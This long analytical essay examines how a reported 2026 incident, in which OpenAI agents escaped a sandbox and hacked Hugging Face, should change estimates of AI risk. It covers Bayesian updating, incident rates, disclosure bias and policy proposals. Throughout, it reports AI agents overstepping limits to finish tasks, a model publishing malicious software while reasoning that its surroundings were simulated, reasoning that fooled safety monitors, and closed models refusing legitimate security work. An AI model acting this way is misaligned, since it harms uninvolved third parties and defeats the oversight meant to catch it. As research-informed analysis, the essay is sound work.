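Some people took the post for marketing because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Goedecke replies in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many AI researchers have sincerely held this view, and written about it, since the mid-2000s. If so, the estimate should count as an honest opinion, but the view's age suggests that the events of July did not produce it. Axios adds that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.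 The public hears it more as passengers would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

Newport guesses that Hubinger had in mind the kind of agent involved in the summer's attacks, which had hacking tools and few safeguards and could run unsupervised for days. He doubts that such agents can become superintelligent, and thinks companies could stop building them and lose almost no revenue. Newport's guess about Hubinger is probably wrong. Gaydio, a British radio station, reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models "low" and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI builds a smarter version of itself, which he said was "happening faster than we thought".

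The incidents therefore seem to have little influence on his figure. They give some support to his remark that Anthropic is not clearly on track to align superintelligence, since they show that existing training failed to keep much weaker systems within their limits. But he said he was worried about how quickly AI is improving itself, and the incidents are not evidence about that.

If he meant extinction through loss of control, his figure also combines two estimates that he didn't give separately, the chance of a lasting loss of control within ten years and the chance that extinction follows it. Someone who put the first at 30% would have to put the second at more than a third to reach his total, while someone who put the first at 90% would need only a little over 11% for the second. The July attack might reasonably change the first estimate, but it provides almost no evidence about the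 second.

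## How much an incident should change a probability estimate

Suppose that in June 2026 someone gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century, and in July read about the attack on Hugging Face. Probability theory shows what their new estimate should depend on, but not what it should be.

### Bayes' rule

The rule for revising an estimate in the light of evidence carries the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

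$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, however dramatic the evidence.

Two cases with invented numbers show how differently one event can change the probability of two claims. The first is the narrow claim that agents will cross limits without being asked, to finish a task. Someone undecided gives it a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1. If an event like the July attack is 20 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

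For the claim that AI will cause extinction this century, a starting estimate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If the same event is only 1.2 times as probable in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, the odds become 1.2 to 19, or about 6%.

The incident greatly raises the probability of the narrow claim, that agents tend to cross limits, because investigators observed them doing so. If agents had no such tendency, hundreds of them would be very unlikely to attack a company they knew was off limits. The incident raises the probability of extinction less, because extinction also depends on much that happens after agents cross limits, and agents could well cross them in futures where everyone survives.

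### Why people dispute the second ratio

The 1.2 is much harder to defend than the 20 because it compares two whole futures, but the ratio does have an upper limit. The numerator of a likelihood ratio is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the denominator. Here the denominator is the chance of such an incident in a future without extinction. Someone who thinks that chance was at least 50% can't use a ratio above 2, which would raise a 5% estimate to about 9.5%. The limit is 1.2 for someone who would have put the chance at 83%, and 10 for someone who would have put it at 10%, in which case the 5% estimate could rise to as much as 34%.

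Much of the sceptical commentary on the July incident gives reasons to think it was likely even if AI turns out to be safe. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the test was run with safeguards off, so it measured the upper limit of what the model could do and not its normal behaviour. Newport notes that the creators of ExploitGym had often seen agents succeed through a weakness other than the one they were given. He takes this as a sign that language models are unpredictable, which they would also be in a safe future.

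The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems with tightly linked parts will produce accidents sooner or later. If the July incident was an accident of that kind, it would have been likely whether or not AI is on course to kill anyone. Even Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, finds "small comfort" in the system not having set a high-level goal of its own. Evidence of such a goal would have deserved a larger ratio, because it would be less likely in a future where AI stays under control.

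On the other side, Pueyo writes that the escape is exactly what people who expect disaster had predicted, so their other predictions are now more likely. This reasoning is valid but limited, because a successful prediction makes a theory more likely only at the expense of rivals that predicted something else. The July escape counts most against the view that an AI agent could never act outside its users' intentions. It counts much less against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who were too confident about companies' precautions but never claimed that agents couldn't do this.

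An estimate can also be updated without choosing a ratio directly, for example by revising the probability of one premise. Raising the third of Carlsmith's six premises from 40% to 60% increases their product from about 5% to about 8%, which is equivalent to a ratio of about 1.5.

The ratio could even be below 1 if early incidents frighten people into taking precautions. Pueyo says his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone probably fell after the attack. He found the hack scary, but he also saw people finally reacting to it, including more than a thousand AI company employees who signed a letter about slowing development. His update combines two pieces of evidence, the attack and the response. If the response fades, he would have to undo the reassuring part of the update and keep the rest.

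### How investigation can change a ratio

The likelihood ratio for the narrow claim is also open to argument, but investigators can gather evidence about it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an innocent explanation for the first three break-ins the company disclosed. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If the models sincerely believed that nothing was real, even a model with no tendency to cross limits might have done the same, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

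In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic tested this explanation by resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in a recorded run, here with edited evidence. The model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

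Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and admitted that it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. This weakens the innocent explanation for Mythos 5, so the incident now warrants a larger likelihood ratio than it did in July, although the event itself has not changed. The result was more encouraging for Opus 4.7, an older model, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was not allowed.

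None of this affects the ratio for extinction much. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of these cases, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

### Cowen and Alexander on the mild outcome

The best-known exchange about updating concerns how little harm the July attack did. In *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), a short post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, the economist Tyler Cowen lists three updates a reader might make. The incident came sooner and was more dramatic than he expected, which is a reason to worry more. However, "inferior Chinese cyber-defense" seemed to perform just fine, and as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed, which are both reasons to worry less. He calls the net effect of these bare hypotheses "indeterminate" and complains that few people pay attention to the two reasons to worry less.

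Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, reads this as taking comfort from the mild outcome and answers with three comparisons. A doctor diagnoses early cancer, and the first symptom the patient notices is a slight cough. Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and the first bomb lands on an empty part of a ship. A hurricane approaches, and its outermost cloud brings light rain. In each case people learn that the danger is real and that its first effect was mild, but the mildness is no comfort because they already know that cancers grow, bombs kill and hurricanes are stronger towards the centre.

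Bayes' rule makes it possible to say where they differ. The evidence has two parts, that an attack happened and that it was mild, and the likelihood ratio splits accordingly:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid H)}{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(\text{mild} \mid \text{attack}, H)}{P(\text{mild} \mid \text{attack}, \text{not } H)}.$$

Cowen is right that the second factor should count for something. If the first big incident had killed a thousand people, nearly everyone would have become more worried, so an incident that killed nobody must be at least slightly reassuring. Alexander is right that the factor is probably close to 1, because a first incident is likely to be mild whether or not extinction follows. Suppose that first incidents are mild in 95% of futures that end in extinction and 99% of those that don't. The second factor is then 0.96, and the person who started at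 5% moves to 5.7% instead of 5.9%. The second factor would halve the odds only for someone who thought that about half of the futures that end in extinction begin with an obviously serious incident.

But Alexander's comparisons assume part of what he needs to prove. Doctors know how cancers develop because they have seen millions of them, whereas nobody has seen an AI system progress from stealing credentials to killing people. Alexander says he relies instead on the usual understanding of how harmful hacking is and on the steady improvement of AI. Both are good reasons to expect worse hacks, and to keep worrying about them after reading Cowen's post, but they are much weaker reasons to expect extinction.

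Alexander is also right about Cowen's second update, because the Chinese model only analysed records of the attack. But he overcorrects when he describes the agents as getting everything they wanted and then leaving. Hugging Face's own defences locked out the agents that remained.

The claim that nobody was harmed depends on what counts as harm. Another post on the same blog, Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), calls the attack "a very serious breach" and observes that Hugging Face bore the cost of OpenAI's experiment. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Anthropic later revealed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records, but Cowen could not have known this when he wrote.

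### People who expected it

Alexander thinks the attack hardly calls for an update. He calls it the most predictable thing in the world and finds it hard to "inhabit the worldview of people who updated on this". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", which surprised Alexander because Altman has read the literature on AI risk.

The arithmetic supports Alexander if he was that confident beforehand. With the same ratio of 20, someone who already gave the narrow claim 95% rises only to 99.7%, while someone who gave it 10% rises to 69%. Two people can therefore read the same report, reason equally well and react quite differently, so the size of someone's reaction is better evidence of their earlier view than of the danger.

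Still, people can easily claim afterwards that they saw an event coming. Those who wrote their expectations down beforehand, as Carlsmith did in 2021 with his list of worrying misconduct, have a stronger claim than those who only remember being unsurprised. Even they can learn from details they did not predict, such as the date or the fact that some agents gave up their own chances to help others. Altman's remark does not necessarily mean that his estimate had changed, because someone can hold a probability for years without feeling anything about it.

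A second incident deserves less weight once people have heard about the first. The software developer Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reported a "complete lack of surprise" that Anthropic found break-ins when it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. That reaction was reasonable, because similar companies that train similar models in similar ways are likely to have similar problems. The ratio for Anthropic's cases therefore has to treat the July incident as already known. Applying the ratio of 20 twice, once for each company, would multiply the odds by 400 and overstate the evidence.

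### One run in 47,000

A rate would be more useful than a string of anecdotes, and Anthropic's first review seems to offer one. Three incidents in 141,006 test runs is about 1 in 47,000. Because three is such a small number, the true rate could be quite different. If the incidents were independent of one another, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, and a 95% interval would cover expected counts from 0.62 to 8.77. These are the values at which three incidents would be surprisingly many or surprisingly few:

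$$P(X \geq 3 \mid \lambda = 0.62) \approx P(X \leq 3 \mid \lambda = 8.77) \approx 0.025.$$

Here $X$ is the number of incidents and $\lambda$ is the expected number. Dividing 141,006 by the two values of $\lambda$ gives an interval from about 1 in 228,000 to about 1 in 16,000.

The incidents were not independent. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, because a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one. All six took place in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same mistake in the set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations "rather than four independent model failures". The number of incidents might have been zero without that mistake, or dozens with a few more tests of the same design. The interval accounts for chance variation in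 individual runs but not for the chance that a partner leaves a connection open.

The July incident is an extreme case of the same problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack, so a naive estimate of the participation rate would be a few per cent at most. Among agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours, the rate was over 90%. An agent's behaviour depended heavily on what others had posted, and some of this dependence went back months. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted by asator in *Böse KI (creepy edition)*, stresses that later agents built on methods that earlier ones had found and shared.

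Statisticians have a simple correction for groups like this. If $n$ cases come in groups of size $m$, and $\rho$ measures how strongly members of a group resemble each other (0 for not at all, 1 for perfectly), the cases carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a single group of 700 agents and, purely for illustration, a $\rho$ of 0.5, the result is about 2. Seven hundred participants would then be worth roughly two independent observations of how the system tends to act. The attack was no less harmful for that, of course.

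The choice of denominator matters even more. After the first review, Anthropic found a fourth incident and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It found no further case of similar severity. In AISI's hacking tests, 10 of 122 runs involved misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the models in those tests were deliberately given internet access.

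| What the count covers | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review, by incident | 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's first review, by run | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, by incident | 4 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| AISI's hacking tests, by run | 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5 | – | – | About 80% |
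| Anthropic's simulated replication, two newer models | – | – | About 30% |

The highest rate is nearly 100 million times the lowest, yet the figures don't contradict one another. A break-in requires both an opening and a model that takes it:

$$P(\text{break-in}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{break-in} \mid \text{opening}).$$

Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave the models no opening, so the 1 in 120 million figure is weak evidence about the models. In the replication, Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, so the 80% and 30% figures come close to measuring the second factor alone. However, they come from a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that it was one.

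Averages can also hide differences between models. *AI Security and Loss of Control* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that AISI's 122 runs covered seven models, but that Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The average rate of 1 in 12 is too low for Mythos 5 and too high for the five models that took none.

### How searching and disclosure affect the count

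The public knows only about incidents that someone looked for, recognised and chose to publish:

$$\text{published incidents} = \text{incidents} \times P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{detection} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{publication} \mid \text{detection}).$$

A rise in the number on the left may come from any of the four factors on the right. The earliest of Anthropic's cases dates from January, but between July and September 2026 it must have looked as if AI systems had suddenly begun breaking into companies. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. None of the affected organisations that it could reach at first had noticed anything. Anthropic might still have counted no incidents if the attack on Hugging Face had not happened.

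Searches also miss incidents. The first review overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, including the one containing the fourth incident. Anthropic also tested new monitors on the known cases and found that they would have missed the most worrying one, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. If the models that reason most persuasively are also the hardest to catch, the published cases will understate the conduct that matters most.

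Companies also choose whether to publish incidents. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to release so much detail about what happened in July. A company may keep quiet to protect its reputation, or it may see some benefit in disclosure, since an apology for an AI that accidentally hacked a real company "doubles as an advertisement", as Lawfare puts it. Nobody outside the companies can tell which motive is stronger.

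The bias can also make the danger look larger. Companies search hardest for misconduct in hacking tests, where it is most likely, and journalists pick the most dramatic examples. So readers can be confident that the published cases are an incomplete sample, but they can't simply multiply the number of cases by some factor to get the true total.

### Heinrich's triangle

People who investigate industrial accidents have argued for almost a century about whether many small failures predict a large one. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there are 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top.

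*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) separates the theory's claim that accident numbers form a triangle from its claim that minor and severe accidents have similar causes. The first claim is fairly well supported, since minor injuries do outnumber serious ones, but the ratio differs from company to company, and nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records are lost.

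The second idea is more controversial. Manuele (2011) calls it a myth that reducing the frequency of accidents brings an equivalent reduction in severe injuries. A factory can prevent most cut fingers without doing anything about a boiler that might explode. The 2018 study, which used data from more than 25,000 workplaces, is more favorable to Heinrich. Its lead author, the government statistician Patrick Yorio, told the trade magazine ISHN that less severe events in a mine can help predict a later death there.

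Heinrich's ratio itself is useless for AI. One British think tank counted an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day last summer, and applying the ratio mechanically to that figure would predict a major accident about every four weeks. But the count mixes very different kinds of conduct, and Heinrich's "major" accident was an injury to a worker. No data set contains a human extinction, so nobody can estimate how many small incidents go with one.

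Yorio's finding about mines is more relevant. OpenAI's agents misused its package store in May and June, and the much larger break-out in July used the same store under the same conditions of impossible tasks and shared access. The small events predicted the large one because they had the same causes. It is reasonable to expect a serious containment failure at a company that has had many minor ones. Extinction would need further causes that these failures don't share, such as control over weapons or industry, so the prediction gets weaker toward the top of the triangle.

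Manuele's objection also applies to the remedies. Developers can train models not to cheat in ways developers have already seen, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's honeypot test suggests that this works. But a fall in such cheating should lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe only if cheating and catastrophe have the same causes.

### Near misses

In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, tested how people respond to near misses, events that could have been disasters but weren't. People who learned that earlier risks had ended well by luck tended to treat this much like success and became more willing to take the same risk again. With Matthew Cronin, they later found that the effect depends on whether people see the event as a disaster that did not happen, which they take as a sign of resilience and relax, or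 as one that almost happened, which they take as a sign of vulnerability and become more careful.

Cowen, in his third update, treats July as a sign of resilience. Alexander, in his comparisons, and Haggstrom treat it as a sign of vulnerability, and Haggstrom warns that relaxing because "nothing truly bad has happened" is "exactly the wrong reaction". Dillon and Tinsley's research explains why people are tempted to relax, but it can't show that they are wrong to do so in a given case. That depends on whether something reliable prevented the harm or everyone was lucky.

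Defences, and apparently luck, limited the harm in 2026. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intruders, and the public software registry's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, although 15 machines had run it by then. Those defences would probably work again against a similar attack. But it was apparently luck that so many of the July agents' runs ended on 12 July, before OpenAI knew there was an attack to stop.

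A near miss usually can't be replayed to find out how lucky it was, but one involving an AI model sometimes can. In one of the break-ins by Anthropic's models, an internal research model, the newest of the three involved, identified its target as real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic at first found this encouraging. It later restarted the model from points in the same run, and in most of the reruns the model continued the attack.

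## The policies the incidents are used to support

Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure in July, two members of Congress had proposed letting the federal government shut down AI systems, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for the means to slow development. Nvidia, the chipmaker, had also formed an alliance to promote open models, whose weights anyone can download. These proposals rest on different parts of the argument, and most don't depend on the claim about extinction.

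### Slowing down

The employees who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Astral Codex Ten. They are asking for the ability to slow down rather than a slowdown itself, and the request deals more with AI that builds better AI than with agents that escape a sandbox. A copy of the public list made on 28 July shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed, and Amodei's name appeared soon after publication.

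Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, reads the letter as an attempt to solve a coordination problem. Each company believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its competitors would carry on, and people reason the same way about the United States and China. The problem gets easier once everyone knows that the others would stop too. An agreement with China would still need a way for each side to check that the other wasn't secretly training larger models. Scott Alexander agrees that stopping alone would do little. He guesses that removing any one company would slow the field by less than 10%, and that the field might speed up if the company's staff and investors moved to the leader.

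In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) relies much more directly on the July attack. He says that the attack and AI's growing role in building its successors convinced him to call for slower progress. First, he wants each leading company to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check how it trains models and report incidents. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Nobody would have to stop training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time. He would also keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

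Amodei also answers an old objection to slowing down, that nobody could say how to use the extra time. He thinks this was fair in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn from how current models misbehave. This depends on the July conduct reflecting a real tendency that will persist in more capable systems. His botnet forecast goes further but still describes a recoverable disaster, so even a reader who finds extinction absurd could want to avoid it.

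Musk endorsed the essay but seems to favor a more limited slowdown than it proposes. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have protected Hugging Face, because most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

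Soares's institute wants an international halt. Its researchers have drafted an agreement under which countries would not build superintelligence until they could do so safely. They acknowledge that the world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and verification could leak sensitive information. They also see some risk that the agreement would help authoritarians, though less than on the present course. Alexander paraphrases Soares as calling the employees' letter too little, too late.

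The case for a halt on this scale depends on the claims that people could permanently lose control of AI and that this could kill everyone. The evidence supports these claims least directly. Some people would consider permanent disempowerment reason enough for a halt, even if nobody died. Soares had already made the case before the July attack, so the attack adds little to it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong, and wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant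 country. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states but would not address Amodei's other two reasons.

### Liability, controls and a kill switch

Narayanan and Kapoor also write about pacing the frontier, but they would do it largely through standards for how AI companies govern themselves. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that companies should be liable for what their agents do and that lawmakers should make this clear. The Indian Express reports that they would extend this liability to agents a company uses internally during development and testing, which would cover the July attack.

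The case for liability relies on very little of the argument. If the attack happened and Hugging Face had to pay for repairs, its claim for damages doesn't depend on whether the agents had a trained drive to score well. Narayanan and Kapoor's call for investment in outside control requires one further assumption, that agents will keep crossing limits as they become more capable.

Amodei partly agrees. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. He also says that liability is not enough by itself, which is surely right for the largest harms. A company can compensate Hugging Face for rebuilding its servers, but it would probably go bankrupt before paying for a disaster on the scale of Amodei's botnet, and no one could sue after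 an extinction.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

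Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

The bill is poorly suited to the attack that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), so it might not have covered the July attack. OpenAI also already had a switch but didn't know it needed to use it.

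In the magazine Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to resolve an intrusion immediately. He also warns that companies may settle for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His point about speed is strong for a break-in that spreads within hours, as July's did, but weaker for an agent that stays active for weeks or a developer that refuses to act.

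A shutdown power makes most sense to someone who thinks dangerous break-outs are likely but a lasting loss of control is still avoidable, because nobody could use the power once control was lost for good. The bill sets a much lower threshold for loss of control. According to HuffPost Greece's *HΠΑ*, the bill defines a "loss of control scenario" as a model carrying out a dangerous act that its developer did not intend.

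### Open models and the case against new restraint

Clément Delangue drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. He told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models, which they can use without permission, because closed models refuse a lot of legitimate security work. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* traces Nvidia's alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to the same frustration with closed models, though its writer, Casey Newton, sees the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort.

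The case for open models depends on only one fact, that commercial models refused to help in July. AI companies could instead give a version with fewer filters to defenders they have vetted. Those defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another company, a problem that Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University raises. Hugging Face could avoid this by running the Chinese model on its own servers.

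Open models also make a slowdown harder to enforce. An Nvidia-led coalition concedes in a letter that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". OpenAI could withdraw its research model, but no developer can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Anyone who takes lasting loss of control seriously therefore has a reason to oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expects governments to restrict these models, and thinks governments would then owe organisations more help defending themselves.

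President Trump has resisted new restraints on AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he bristles at anything that might hinder an industry he considers critical for global competition and the stock market. In September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors.

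His administration has been less hands-off in practice. Kahn and Forlini write that in June it briefly put export controls on two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable them for everyone, and lifted the controls after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI said the government had also asked it to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds the lessons of the attack "more encouraging than people realize". In Stratechery's *Hugging Face*, a page that collects his articles on the company, he calls Amodei's proposal unrealistic and says it seems aimed mostly at political control of AI. Someone could accept all six claims and still find the proposal unrealistic, either because no government could enforce a slowdown or because an American slowdown would only give China the lead. Refuting the extinction argument, in turn, would not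 show that AI needs no new rules.

### What stands without extinction

| Policy | What it needs from the argument | If extinction is not a real possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for damage by agents | The attack happened and an outsider paid for it | Stands |
| Open models for defenders | The attack happened and closed models refused to help | Stands, and faces fewer objections |
| Security rules and outside control | Agents tend to cross limits and will keep doing so | Stands |
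| A shutdown power | Agents in ordinary use could cause catastrophic harm | Stands |
| A coordinated slowdown | The tendency will persist while abilities grow quickly | Stands, with a weaker case |
| An international halt | People could lose control for good, with the worst results | Mostly falls |
| No new restraint | Nothing | Gets stronger, but does not follow |

The halt differs from the rest because of its cost. Roughly speaking, a policy is worth having if

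$$\Delta p \times L > C,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction it brings in the probability of some harm, $L$ is the size of the harm, and $C$ is what the policy costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents have a 10% chance of causing half a trillion dollars of damage, and that outside evaluators would halve that chance. The evaluators would then be worth up to

$$0.05 \times \$500\text{ billion} = \$25\text{ billion},$$

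which is presumably far more than they would cost. A halt that removed the danger entirely would be worth $50 billion on the same numbers. That is very little to set against the worldwide loss of whatever more advanced AI would have brought.

If the harm is extinction, $L$ is so large that even a small reduction in its probability could justify a halt. The case for Soares's proposal therefore depends heavily on the dispute about extinction, the case for a slowdown of a year or two depends on it less, and the case for an audit hardly depends on it. Amodei, whose father died a few years before doctors had a cure for his disease, knows that people can also die because of delay.

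### Who gains from the story

Some people were suspicious of the companies' warnings before the attack. In June, after Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself, Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. After the attack, the robotics professor Hedvig Kjellström suggested to a Swedish newspaper that it might have been a publicity stunt to show what OpenAI's models could do.

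Haggstrom, who reports Kjellström's remark, says this is very clearly untrue. He worries that some people are so sure agents can't act outside their users' intentions that when one does, they conclude everyone is lying. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the stunt theory "ridiculous", pointing out that OpenAI was slow to notice and that law enforcement was involved. Hugging Face's own logs are stronger evidence than either man's opinion, and they show that the attack was not invented.

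A more careful version of the suspicion accepts that the attack was real but holds that OpenAI gains by presenting a security lapse as a feat of its model. Kahn and Forlini describe the story of a model powerful enough to hack a company by itself as both an alarming admission and "a subtle brag". Newton concedes that this version is slightly stronger, but doubts that any benefit outweighs the risk of having a model that might attack other companies. Jake Williams, a security researcher at IANS Research, expects the incident to put customers off. He asks why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the cause was a failure of control in its own laboratory. The incident could both help and hurt OpenAI, since an investor may admire the same ability that alarms a hospital choosing a supplier.

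Alexander rejects the hype theory because Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had paused training after the attack. Alexander argues that nobody would invent an incident that disrupted their own product cycle and profits. He promises to "eat crow" if it turns out that OpenAI needed to pause anyway to rearrange its chips. OpenAI's later pause in September and its decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra make that explanation less likely.

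The strength of this evidence depends on how much the pauses set OpenAI back, and Altman did not say how much training had stopped. They are still good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, though its forecast could be sincere and wrong. They don't refute the more careful suspicion, because a company can stop work for a genuine reason and then describe that reason in a flattering way.

Critics also see a commercial interest in the calls for a slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share sale and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to win complicated rules that only large companies could follow. That accusation fits the Kill Switch Act poorly, because the Act's thresholds would spare nearly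 every start-up. The suspicion of commercial motives is harder to dismiss for a coordinated slowdown, since Amodei himself promotes it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The other side has interests too. Alexander points out that Hugging Face's business benefits when open models become more prominent, and that Delangue asked for $100 million to help the site's community build cyber defences. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Ignoring everyone with something to gain would exclude most of the people with first-hand knowledge.

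When a source has an interest in a claim, readers have reason to ask for independent evidence, but how much the interest matters depends on the claim. OpenAI's motives give little reason to doubt that the attack happened, because outsiders have confirmed the main facts. Nobody can check an insider's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction in the same way. A reader may reasonably give the estimate less weight because of who offers it, but would need other grounds for calling it wrong.

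### Molnar's charge and the "warning shot"

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, criticizes how companies use such stories. She told The Indian Express that they change their description of AI to suit themselves. When the harm is spectacular, they call the system autonomous and surprising and present themselves as its concerned stewards, but when the harm is mundane, they call it a mere tool and blame an operator for ignoring the documentation. She calls this "responsibility laundering". She also argues that if only the builders can understand a technology, they get to define its risks, a problem regulators have faced before with tobacco and pharmaceuticals.

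Testing the charge would require comparing a company's public statements about dramatic incidents with its defence against ordinary complaints. OpenAI's August reports fit it only in part, because they describe the company's own missed warnings as well as the models' conduct. The two descriptions can also both be true. Newton says that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that the models are not fully under their control. Firm liability rules would remove much of the advantage of switching between them, since a company would have to pay under either description.

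Molnar's concern does apply to the phrase "warning shot". Outside experts used it before OpenAI did. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, called the attack "a clear warning shot" the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and Häggström called it the clearest so far. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* reports that OpenAI adopted the phrase in its August account. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI meant that the attack was a warning for itself and "for the world".

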